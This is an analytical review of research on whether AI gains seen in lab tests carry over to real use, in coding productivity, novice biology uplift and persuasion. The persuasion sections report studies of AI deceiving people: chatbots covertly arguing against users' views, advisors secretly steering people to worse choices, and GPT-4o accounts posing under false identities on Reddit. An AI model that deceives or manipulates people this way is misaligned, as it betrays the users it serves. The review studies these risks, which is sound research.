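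Project size also mattered. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and developers reported that AI performed worse in large, complex projects. It also lacked the unwritten knowledge of experienced contributors. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. They used it anyway, probably because they thought it was helping. Before the trial they expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% saving and machine-learning researchers 38%.

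With 16 developers, the comparisons between groups of tasks were too small to establish any single cause. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence about the age of the code. It compared the monthly output of developers at one software company before and after they started using AI. They produced 44% more pull requests in repositories created since 2022 but only 12% more in older ones, and the 12% increase was not statistically different from zero. The newer repositories also use more modern technology, so the age of the code may not be the reason for the difference.

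General experience seems to affect the gain less consistently than knowledge of the particular project does. Less experienced programmers gained more in Peng's experiment and in the company trials. At Google, there was weak evidence of the opposite, and He and colleagues found no significant difference between engineers of different seniority. These results are compatible if senior engineers still gain a lot when working in unfamiliar files, but not much when working on a project they have maintained for years.

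Quality standards explain another part of the difference. Peng's task was complete once the program passed twelve tests, but METR's developers had to satisfy project reviewers who cared about style, documentation and new tests. Becker and colleagues had early evidence that autonomous agents could often write the core of a solution for these projects but left out documentation or tests, or broke formatting rules. A laboratory task that ends when the code works leaves out much of this work.

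### Bottlenecks after the code is written

Even when an assistant makes coding much faster, someone still has to review the code, combine it with other people's work and decide when to release it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how much of the gain remains after these stages. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared those who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. Together, autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents raised commits by 180% but raised releases, the packaged versions of software that developers offer to users, by only 30%.

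The gap between commits and releases is a little smaller when both figures cover the same tools. Demirer and colleagues obtained each figure by adding up the effects of different kinds of tool, but the figure for releases leaves out autonomous agents, which cannot release software themselves. Without those agents, commits rose by about 140%.

To explain the loss, they use a standard economic formula for combining two inputs, known as a constant-elasticity production function:

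Y = [w × A^ρ + (1 − w) × H^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

Y is output, A is the input that AI helps to produce, such as code, and H is the human input that has to go with it, such as review. The weight w determines how much output depends on A. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is high, plenty of code can make up for a shortage of reviewers. As σ approaches zero, the inputs have to come in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels, so extra code adds almost nothing without extra review.

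Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. Suppose that A, H and Y all start at 1, that AI then multiplies A by 2.8 (an increase of 180%), and that human input stays the same. With equal weights, which are purely illustrative, the result is:

Y = [0.5 × 2.8⁻³ + 0.5 × 1⁻³]^(−1/3) = (0.023 + 0.5)^(−1/3) ≈ 1.24

Nearly three times as much code therefore yields only about 24% more output. Doubling the code again would raise the gain to just under 26%, and no amount of code could raise it above 26%. Once code is this plentiful, almost all further progress depends on the people who handle it. Adding 10% more human input instead of doubling the code would raise the gain to 36%.

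Demirer and colleagues estimated a weight of 0.75, not 0.5, and they apply the formula five times, once for each step from lines of code to releases. They estimated both the weight and the elasticity from autocomplete alone because autocomplete helps only with writing code. The table compares the measured effects with those calculated by applying the formula to the measured 228% increase in lines of code.

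| Stage | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, formula | Interactive agents, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | Starting point | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +54% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +30% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +19% | +65% |
| Repositories worked on | +14% | +13% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +9% | +20% |

The formula fits the autocomplete results well, but this is weak evidence for the theory because Demirer and colleagues chose the two numbers to match these same five results. The column for interactive agents is more informative. If agents only helped people write lines of code, the formula would allow the number of files changed to rise by at most 59%. The actual increase was 187%, which suggests that agents also help directly with later stages. Bottlenecks can therefore move or widen as the tools improve.

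The formula also holds human input fixed, whereas real developers can spend the time they save on reviewing and releasing software. The percentages may also fall because AI often writes wordier code, which exaggerates the increase in lines, and because some releases come after the 30 weeks that the study covered. The gains in commits may be somewhat overstated, because people tend to adopt a tool when they are starting a busy period. When Demirer and colleagues tested this with Docker, a popular tool without AI, commits were still 23% higher months after adoption, which is much less than the 109% for interactive agents but not negligible.

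After release, software still has to find users. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat. Demirer and colleagues could not tell whether the additional apps were poor or people had too little time to discover them.

At the company that He and colleagues studied, managers tried to force more work through the bottleneck. In June 2025, the chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, active developers were writing 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2. Some of that increase might have happened without AI. In their preferred estimate, which compares developers with coworkers in the same month, He and colleagues attribute a 46% rise to AI. Output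 rose by only about 12% when a developer started using AI and grew as the developer used it more, so a short trial would have missed most of the gain.

The share of work that developers later reverted, or undid, did not rise. But the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the company coped mainly by automating reviews. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. People also commented on fewer of the changes they did review. The steady revert rate is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it doesn't capture faults that nobody has noticed or code that works today and will be hard to maintain next year.

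### How field studies can miss a gain

Some field studies find small gains partly because they leave out the people and tasks with the largest gains. METR had this problem when, from August 2025, it repeated its trial with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimated that AI changed task time by −18% for the returning developers (confidence interval −38% to +9%) and by −4% for the new ones (−15% to +9%). The original trial had estimated a 19% increase (+2% to +39%). The new estimates suggest that AI had begun to save time, but neither rules out a small slowdown.

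METR considers the new figures unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to take part if they had to do half their tasks without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting work that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers choosier.

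A trial can underestimate the time AI saves if developers withhold the tasks where it helps most. Suppose AI saves 50% of the time on a quarter of a developer's tasks and 5% on the rest, and all tasks would take equally long without it. The average saving is about 16%. If the developer withholds half of the tasks with large savings, the trial will measure a saving of about 11%, and if the developer withholds all of them, it will measure 5%. Random assignment cannot correct this because it applies only to the tasks that developers submit.

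An outside reanalysis of METR's data is consistent with this explanation. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speedup of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers would have been most likely to withhold such tasks from the experiment.

Time savings are harder to measure when developers work on several tasks at once. Some of METR's developers did unrelated work while an agent was busy and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a language model to estimate how long an experienced software engineer would have needed, without AI, to do work that seven staff members had done with AI. The estimates implied that the staff had worked between 1.5 and 13 times as fast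 as such an engineer, and the person with the largest saving ran more than two main agents at once on average. Trials that assign one task at a time may miss the advantage of running several agents at once.

But METR regards those multiples as a soft upper limit, because transcripts of AI use tend to overstate the gain, whereas the trial tended to understate it. People use AI where they expect it to work, and some of the tasks would not have been worth doing without it. Even without AI, the staff would probably have been faster than the engineer assumed in the estimates, because they specialise in the tasks they do. The multiples also leave out the rest of the working day. Someone who works four times as fast for four hours and then spends four hours in meetings gets through 2.5 times as much overall. Epoch AI similarly notes that, without AI, the engineers in its own estimates would have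 built less or built something different.

A field study can also use an outcome that has little room to improve. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) studied a 19-day period in June 2026 when a US export control directive made the model Claude Fable 5 unavailable. Most of its users switched to Opus 4.8, which scored 11 points lower on a standard coding benchmark. The estimated effect of access to Fable 5 was a 1.4 percentage point increase in the share of pull requests merged within a week, with a confidence interval from −1.4 to 4.3. These developers were already getting 93% of their pull requests merged within a week before Fable 5 came out, so the rate could hardly rise. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, developers had merged 95% of them without relying on someone else to do it, so the merge rate did not show whether anyone else would have accepted the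 work.

Hua also counted merged pull requests, which have no such ceiling. In the week after a new model came out, developers who switched to it merged 2.4% more pull requests than those who did not (interval −4.9% to 10.2%). A week may be too short to learn what a new model can do. Demirer and colleagues followed early users of Claude Code for longer and found that their commits rose sharply after the release of a stronger model, Opus 4.5. Better models may thus increase code output well before they increase finished work.

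### Which limits could apply to harmful uses?

Bottlenecks could limit any harmful project that needs more than information or code. If a model speeds up the planning of an attack but the attacker must still obtain materials and master a physical technique as slowly as before, the overall gain may be small. The elasticity of 0.25 cannot be assumed to apply to such projects, though, because Demirer and colleagues estimated it from autocomplete in software and warn that their figures may not apply in other fields. A bottleneck also lasts only until someone finds a way around it. The software company automated much of its code review within months, and an attacker might similarly automate the slow step or pay someone else to do it.

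Some harmful uses could be more dangerous than the coding results suggest. METR's developers had little to gain partly because they were experts on their own projects. A person attempting something outside their own field is more like the Google engineers with unfamiliar files and may gain more. That gain could still be limited if the model lacks an experienced laboratory worker's practical know-how, as it lacked the unwritten conventions of METR's projects, because a beginner may not have that knowledge either.

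Code review and documentation standards apply mostly to software that other people will use and maintain. An attacker's program may need to work only once, and no colleague has to approve it. Writing it could be more like building Peng's toy server, where passing the tests was enough, than like contributing to a mature open-source project. Attackers have other requirements, such as avoiding detection, but the coding studies did not measure how well AI helps with those.

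The selection problem could affect any trial that compares people with and without AI, including trials of harmful uplift. Real attackers can choose the tasks on which a model helps most and run several agents at once, while trial participants usually have to do the task they are given. As more people rely on AI, researchers may also find it harder to recruit anyone willing to work without it. If the people who refuse would gain the most from AI, the trial will underestimate the uplift.

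## Do dangerous-capability scores carry over to the people using the model?

In biology, only some of the models' advantage has carried over to the people using them. By 2025, AI models outscored most specialists on virology tests. Novices who could use such models did far better on computer-based biology tasks than novices with only the internet. But in a physical laboratory, access to much the same models did not clearly increase the number of novices who finished the work.

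All of these tests are laboratory studies, even those done at a desk, because nobody can ethically run a field study of people making biological weapons. The best available comparison is therefore between less realistic and more realistic tests.

### From a model alone to a novice with a model

Developers usually start by testing a model alone on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with known answers. In 2025, OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Luca Righetti of METR explains that AI companies could once cite below-expert scores as evidence that a model posed little risk. Models now beat experts on most of these benchmarks, so companies can no longer do this. But a high score doesn't establish that a novice could use the model to do laboratory work.

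Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, measured how much models help novices on the benchmarks themselves. They gave 57 people tasks from eight biology benchmarks and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. In one condition, participants had only the internet. In the other, they could also consult several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%.

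The study describes this as being 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. However, it labels the interval as one for an odds ratio. The odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, and multiplying them by 4.16 gives almost exactly the reported accuracy:

0.05 / 0.95 × 4.16 ≈ 0.22

0.22 / (1 + 0.22) ≈ 0.18

Accuracy itself was therefore about three and a half times as high with a model as without one. If accuracy without a model is fixed at 5%, the interval corresponds to 12% to 27% with one.

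The result depends on only ten people for six of the eight benchmarks, which were the written and multiple-choice tests. These ten came from fields such as English and philosophy and alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 participants had technical training and typically did one longer task each.

The only benchmark on which AI did not improve scores was a long virology design task. Participants scored 53% with AI and 58% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key research paper, so participants did not have to find it. This may mean AI helps novices most when their main difficulty is finding information. But the researchers had accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models had refused to help, so the task is weak evidence either way.

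On four benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues could also compare the novices with experts who worked without AI. Novices with AI outscored the experts on three. On the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, they averaged 28%, compared with 22% for the experts and 5% for novices without AI. (Scores are low because a participant has to identify every correct statement in a list.) The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may have lowered their scores.

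The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On a molecular biology benchmark, the best model scored 49% alone, while novices using AI scored 25%. Most of these novices tried to check the answers they received, but those who deferred more to the models tended to do better. When the novices reported complete confidence in an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult short questions, novices with AI scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%, although a few participants had found the questions online.

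### Novices in a physical laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, spent eight weeks on five tasks that together model the creation of a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

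All participants received four hours of training in how to use AI, but no instructions for the tasks or help from staff. The assessors did not know which group each participant was in.

The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. With AI, 4 of 77 people did (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio, the completion rate with AI divided by the rate without it, was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

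Other outcomes looked better for AI. On a task that involved growing human cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days earlier. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group reached the step. People with AI were more likely to start the tasks and got further through them, although no more of them finished.

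Because there were so few completions, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95% credible interval was 0.74 to 2.62, which means the true value has a 95% probability of being in that range if the statistical model is right. They put the probability of any gain at about 86%.

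On the computer-based tasks, the odds-ratio interval implies that AI multiplied accuracy by between 2.4 and 5.3. This range barely overlaps with the estimate for physical tasks, although the participants and kinds of task also differed. Participants in both studies could use o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so a difference in model generation is unlikely to explain the gap. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) also interprets the two studies as a sign that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

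### Why so few completions cannot rule out a doubling

Suppose AI really doubled the completion rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%. On average, 10 people in the AI group and 5 in the internet group would then finish, but chance could easily move either number by two or three. With 5 completions in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13 for the difference to be statistically significant, so a trial with exactly the expected numbers would have missed the doubling.

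Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, which would mean that AI raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. They had planned the trial assuming completion rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. So few participants finished that two more completions in the AI group would have put it ahead.

The result is still some evidence against a doubling of the completion rate. If AI doubled the rate from 6.6%, only about 6% of such trials would have fewer people finish with AI than without it. Larger effects fit the data worse, and a tripling lies outside the confidence interval.

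### What forecasters expected

While the trial was under way, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict its results. They were 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The table shows their median predictions for completing all three core tasks, as reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* by Parry, Williams and colleagues.

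| | Internet only | With AI | Second figure divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The forecasters were most clearly wrong about how hard the tasks would be. At a completion rate of 27%, about 21 people would have finished with AI, but only four did. It is less certain that the forecasters were wrong about the effect of AI, because the trial's confidence interval for the risk ratio includes 2.3. The virologists were furthest from the actual completion rates, but their median predictions implied the smallest proportional gain from AI. There were only 17 virologists, so the differences between groups of forecasters are uncertain.

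Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters for the probability that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The median answer fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they learned the results. They said they would raise it to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found completion rates of 25% with AI and 5% without. But they did not expect such a result soon. Their median forecast for a repeat with 2026 models was that 7% of the AI group would finish, rising to 11% in 2030. These forecasts could be too low, since AI has improved on benchmarks faster than most forecasters expected.

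### Hands-on skill, poor prompting or wrong advice?

Laboratory work requires tacit knowledge, practical know-how gained by watching others and practising. Text from a chatbot may not convey it well. Both groups in the physical trial rated YouTube more helpful than any other resource, including any single AI model. The pattern seems similar for working scientists. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory. Physical experiments may limit the overall gain from AI in research, much as code review does in software.

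But tacit knowledge was less of a barrier than Hong and colleagues had expected. They thought novices would struggle to grow cells because the work depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. More than half of the internet group succeeded, and this task showed the clearest sign of a benefit from AI.

Some participants also made poor use of the models. A few hardly used them, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, even though a model might have spotted a problem in a photograph. The computer-based study also suggests that novices get less from a model than it can do alone. However, participants who used AI more were not significantly more successful at growing cells, which may be because knowing what to ask matters more than how often they ask.

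A benchmark of newer AI agents illustrates how a knowledgeable user could help them. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave agents the records of real laboratory projects up to a point where the scientists had to choose their next experiment. On average, the two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on the scientists' decisions. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that the agents had the necessary knowledge, and an expert is much more likely than a novice to supply such a hint. The scores may understate the agents' judgement if some choices that differed from the scientists' would also have worked.

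In the physical trial, the models often gave wrong advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reexamined one of the core tasks, which began with planning at a computer and ended with hands-on work. Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials. According to the participants' notebooks, only 29 people ended up following a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. Hands-on work had looked like the main obstacle because the original analysis counted 56 of the 60 as having requested the right materials, even though many of the 56 had also requested wrong ones.

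If better advice had given all 60 people a workable plan, and 41% had carried it out successfully, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. This estimate is probably optimistic, because the people who found a workable plan may also have been better at the hands-on part. Wrong advice also doesn't explain all the failures, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed. But its effect matters for predicting what newer models will do. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and cope better with badly written prompts. Both improvements would help novices without any gain in their own skill.

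### Experts, longer practice and newer models

The physical trial may understate the risk from someone with more time or training. Participants could use AI only during the study's four-hour sessions, and they had only eight weeks to learn both laboratory work and how to get good answers from a model. Righetti, who helped run the trial, writes in METR's article that users can take a long time to learn what a model can do, and that other companies may need months to build useful tools on top of it. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

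In other ways the trial made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker, by providing a fully equipped laboratory and the materials and by simplifying some of the tasks. Both groups had these advantages, which increase completion rates but could raise or lower the measured uplift. If AI mainly helps people find equipment and suppliers, for example, the trial missed that benefit. If obtaining equipment and materials is a barrier that AI cannot lower, the result overstates how far a novice would get with AI.

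*LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a response to the trial, argues that uplift for experts matters more than uplift for novices and will come first. Experts can ask precise questions and notice wrong answers, so their skill is less of a limit on what they get from the model. But they may have less to gain from it, like the experienced developers in METR's coding trial. Only a trial with experts can show which effect is larger in biology.

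The closest evidence comes from system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models. For its April 2026 card on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran a trial in which biologists planned a virology protocol on paper. *Section 2*, an online summary of the card, reports that people using the new model made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those using an earlier model, Opus 4.6. Another summary, *Claude Mythos Preview*, gives a figure of 11.6 for people with only the internet. People using the new model made over 60% fewer critical errors than this last group, but nobody produced a complete protocol. The same model scored 57% on the Virology Capabilities Test, more than twice the experts' average.

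A large reduction in errors may make no practical difference if a single critical error is enough to ruin a protocol. Suppose, purely for illustration, that errors occur independently of one another. The chance of a protocol with none is then e^(−m), where m is the average number of errors:

- With an average of 11.6, the chance is about 1 in 110,000.
- With an average of 4.3, it is about 1 in 74.
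- With an average of 1, it would be more than 1 in 3.

Real errors probably cluster in the weaker protocols, so flawless protocols would be more common than calculated here. But the calculation shows how outcomes could change little for a long time and then rapidly, even as a score improves steadily. A trial that finds no increase in completed work with one model is therefore poor evidence about another model that makes a few fewer errors.

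Anthropic's November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2 describes a more open-ended exercise, in which teams had 16 hours to work on one of two scenarios. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results. Thirteen of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other said they could not have completed the task in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were.

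These figures are less reliable than a comparison with a group that worked without AI would be, because participants in Anthropic's exercise could have overestimated the model's help, as the developers in METR's study did. The low feasibility scores do not depend on participants' impressions, but they apply to written plans, not to attempts to carry them out.

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, Anthropic nonetheless judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judges, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. This is an overall judgement about a newer model, so it doesn't contradict the physical trial, but no published trial of that kind supports it. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude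 Mythos 5.1* urges the company to run more evaluations with human participants and to commission independent risk assessments.

OpenAI's recent tests have a similar gap. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes several new biology tests from November 2026. In one, the model tried to predict unpublished experimental results, and in another it ran a simulated laboratory. None of the tests he describes measures what people can do with the model.

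In their reanalysis, published that month, Rodriguez and colleagues still described uplift trials with more advanced models as future work. A team of four spent more than a year organising the physical trial, which cost $1.9 million, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. Righetti thinks a shortage of people able to run such trials is a bigger obstacle than money. He proposes holding trials about twice a year to check how well benchmark scores predict what people can do. Between trials, developers would continue to run the benchmarks on every new model.

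## Do persuasion effects survive outside a single experimental conversation?

One conversation with a persuasive AI model can move people's opinions by more than 10 points on a 100-point scale. The effect almost disappears when the model has to persuade people covertly during their everyday use of a chatbot, probably in large part because the subject seldom comes up. Researchers have been able to study persuasion, unlike biological uplift, in a field experiment.

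### What the standard experiment measures

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had people rate their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with an AI model or a human persuader, and then rate it again. The conversation had to include at least two exchanges and typically took 14 minutes. Compared with a control group that chatted with an AI model about a neutral topic, elite competitive debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points and the AI models by about 13.

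The control group also rated the policy twice and talked to an AI, so neither can explain the difference. The first rating makes the estimate more precise because researchers can adjust for participants' initial views. However, asking the same question twice within half an hour makes the study's purpose easy to guess, and some participants may give the answer they think the researchers want.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) provides some evidence that participants were not mainly trying to please the researchers. The study's chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points when participants received no warning, but by only 6.3 when they first saw its instructions to persuade them. If they had mainly wanted to please the researchers, learning the chatbot's aim should have increased the shift. A label that only identified the chatbot as AI made no meaningful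 difference.

Other features probably make the estimate larger than it would be among the general public. Participants are paid to pay attention, and Tadepalli (2026) suspects in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that people willing to take part hold their views less firmly. The choice of topics can also raise the estimate. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used 60 issues on which an earlier study had found strong persuasion, and the debaters in the other experiment voted for the positions they expected to argue best.

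Measuring opinions immediately after a conversation also captures changes that will not last. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained after a month. At that rate, a 13-point shift would shrink to about 5 points, which is still a lasting change. Requiring the conversation is a larger departure from ordinary life than measuring opinions immediately, because people can normally ignore a chatbot or change the subject.

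### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, removed that requirement for some participants. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group spent eight weeks with a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

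Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. If the groups were equal in size, the margin of error for a simple comparison of two groups would be about 0.09 standard deviations. The covert effect could therefore be zero, but it is very unlikely to be near 0.36.

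This is better evidence of a gap than the coding meta-analysis, which compared separate studies. In this experiment, participants were randomly assigned to treatments, so differences between people or events during the eight weeks cannot easily explain the result.

But the covert and open conditions differed in at least four ways. The covert chatbot hid its purpose, it could argue only when the topic arose, its arguments competed for attention with the user's own task, and their effect had up to eight weeks to fade. The experiment measures only the combined effect of these differences. Separating them would require more groups, such as people assigned to a conversation with a hidden purpose, or people questioned several weeks after an open conversation.

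Other studies suggest that delay alone probably doesn't explain why the covert effect was smaller than the open conversation's effect. If 36% to 42% of the open conversation's effect remained, it would still be 0.13 to 0.15 standard deviations, about four times the covert effect. However, the fading rate comes from different models and topics, and more of the effect might disappear in a second month.

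Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that revealing the purpose of the persuasion halved its effect, so hiding the purpose does not seem to weaken persuasion either. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted AI advisors about everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy. Advisors that secretly aimed to promote a worse option increased preference for such options by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones, yet most participants called these advisors helpful.

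A covert chatbot may have to argue more gently to avoid detection. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found a clear persuasive effect when researchers told a model to argue for one side, but none from ordinary informational conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also found that the amount of text matters. When they limited the AI to short messages at human typing speed, its effect fell by 4.2 points and it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Someone glancing at an argument while doing something else may read even less text than that.

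The topic may also have come up very rarely. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that only 3–4% of conversations in two public collections of chatbot transcripts were political, even by a broad definition. These collections are not representative of all users, but at that rate, a person who has 100 conversations in eight weeks would have three or four about politics, and quite possibly none about a particular economic policy.

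Researchers could test this explanation by using chat logs to compare people in the covert group who raised the policy at least once with people in the unmodified group who did so. The covert chatbot behaves normally until someone first raises the policy, so it should not affect who does. If the people who raised it moved by much more than 1 point, the average would be small in large part because few people raised it.

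### Changing what people do

A change in behaviour also matters more than a change in a rating. In another part of their research, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI with 18 professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, who held 1,020 conversations. In a separate set of conversations, the AI was more than three times as effective as the canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that only fractions of a pound were at stake, so the result may not apply to larger gifts.

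*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) used a larger sum. Participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity, and some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT or another person. They found the AI's advice more convincing, but neither kind of advice changed how much they gave. This is compatible with the fundraising result, where the model's task was to raise money rather than discuss a decision. The groups had only about 150 people each, so the study could also have missed a modest effect.

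The largest experiments on behaviour measured whether people signed petitions. For *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) recruited 14,779 UK adults for two studies. After a conversation of about seven minutes, participants could go to a separate website and sign a real petition with their name and email address. Compared with a neutral conversation, a persuasive one raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second.

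Effects on attitudes did not predict effects on actions. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first study, the correlation between the effect on support for a petition and the effect on signing it was only 0.05. Across eight persuasion strategies in the second study, the correlation was 0.18. With so few conditions, neither result rules out a moderate relationship. The approximate 95% confidence intervals are −0.47 to 0.55 for the first study and −0.60 to 0.79 for the second.

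The results for individual strategies are more convincing. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their attitudes, but it had the smallest effect on signing, at 16.2 points. A strategy that combined all the others had the largest effect, at 23.7 points. Attitudes also changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the increase in signatures came mainly from those who already did. A conversation can thus get a supporter to act without changing that person's opinion.

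This is a problem for any developer that tests persuasion only with opinion ratings. The ratings correctly show that conversations can influence people, but a developer who uses them to rank models or strategies by danger may get the order wrong. The petition studies show that an effect can extend from opinions to simple actions. However, their participants were paid to have the conversation, so the studies don't show how many people would talk to such a model unprompted.

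### How many people does the argument reach?

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, use a standard distinction from political science. To be persuaded, a person must first receive a message and then accept it. An experiment with a required conversation makes sure that almost everyone receives the message, so it measures only acceptance. For a whole population, both steps count:

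average change = share of people reached × average change among those reached

Suppose a conversation moves opinions by 10 points and a campaign gets 5% of the population to have one (both numbers are invented). The population's average opinion then moves by only 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points, even though the model is as persuasive as it was in the experiment. A coding assistant's average effect shrinks in the same way when most licence holders never open it. The people who respond to the campaign may also be easier or harder to persuade than the paid participants, which would change the 10-point effect itself.

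Real campaigns may reach fewer than 5% of the voters they target. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that a growing number of candidates in the 2026 US midterm elections used chatbots to text with voters. Tadepalli, who cites that report, writes that only 1.7% of the voters one campaign targeted replied. If each reply had led to a 10-point change, the average among all targeted voters would have moved by 0.17 points.

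Finding an audience also costs money. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with AI, compared with $100 through traditional campaigning. Generating a chatbot's messages costs almost nothing, but the saving is only 25% to 52% because the estimate includes the cost of reaching people.

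Tadepalli goes further, arguing that AI persuasion has had little effect in the real world. Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising in the midterms, yet polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. This is weak evidence because it concerns advertisements rather than conversations, many other things affect elections, and an effect of 0.17 points would be impossible to detect given a four-point polling error.

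Linch describes one field study that found strong persuasion. Researchers from Zurich covertly used GPT-4o to answer people on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users invite others to challenge their opinions. The GPT-4o accounts ranked in the 98th percentile of users at changing minds. They also used false identities, such as that of a trauma counsellor, which researchers normally could not allow in an experiment. The result fits the exposure explanation, since people on this forum ask for counterarguments and read them.

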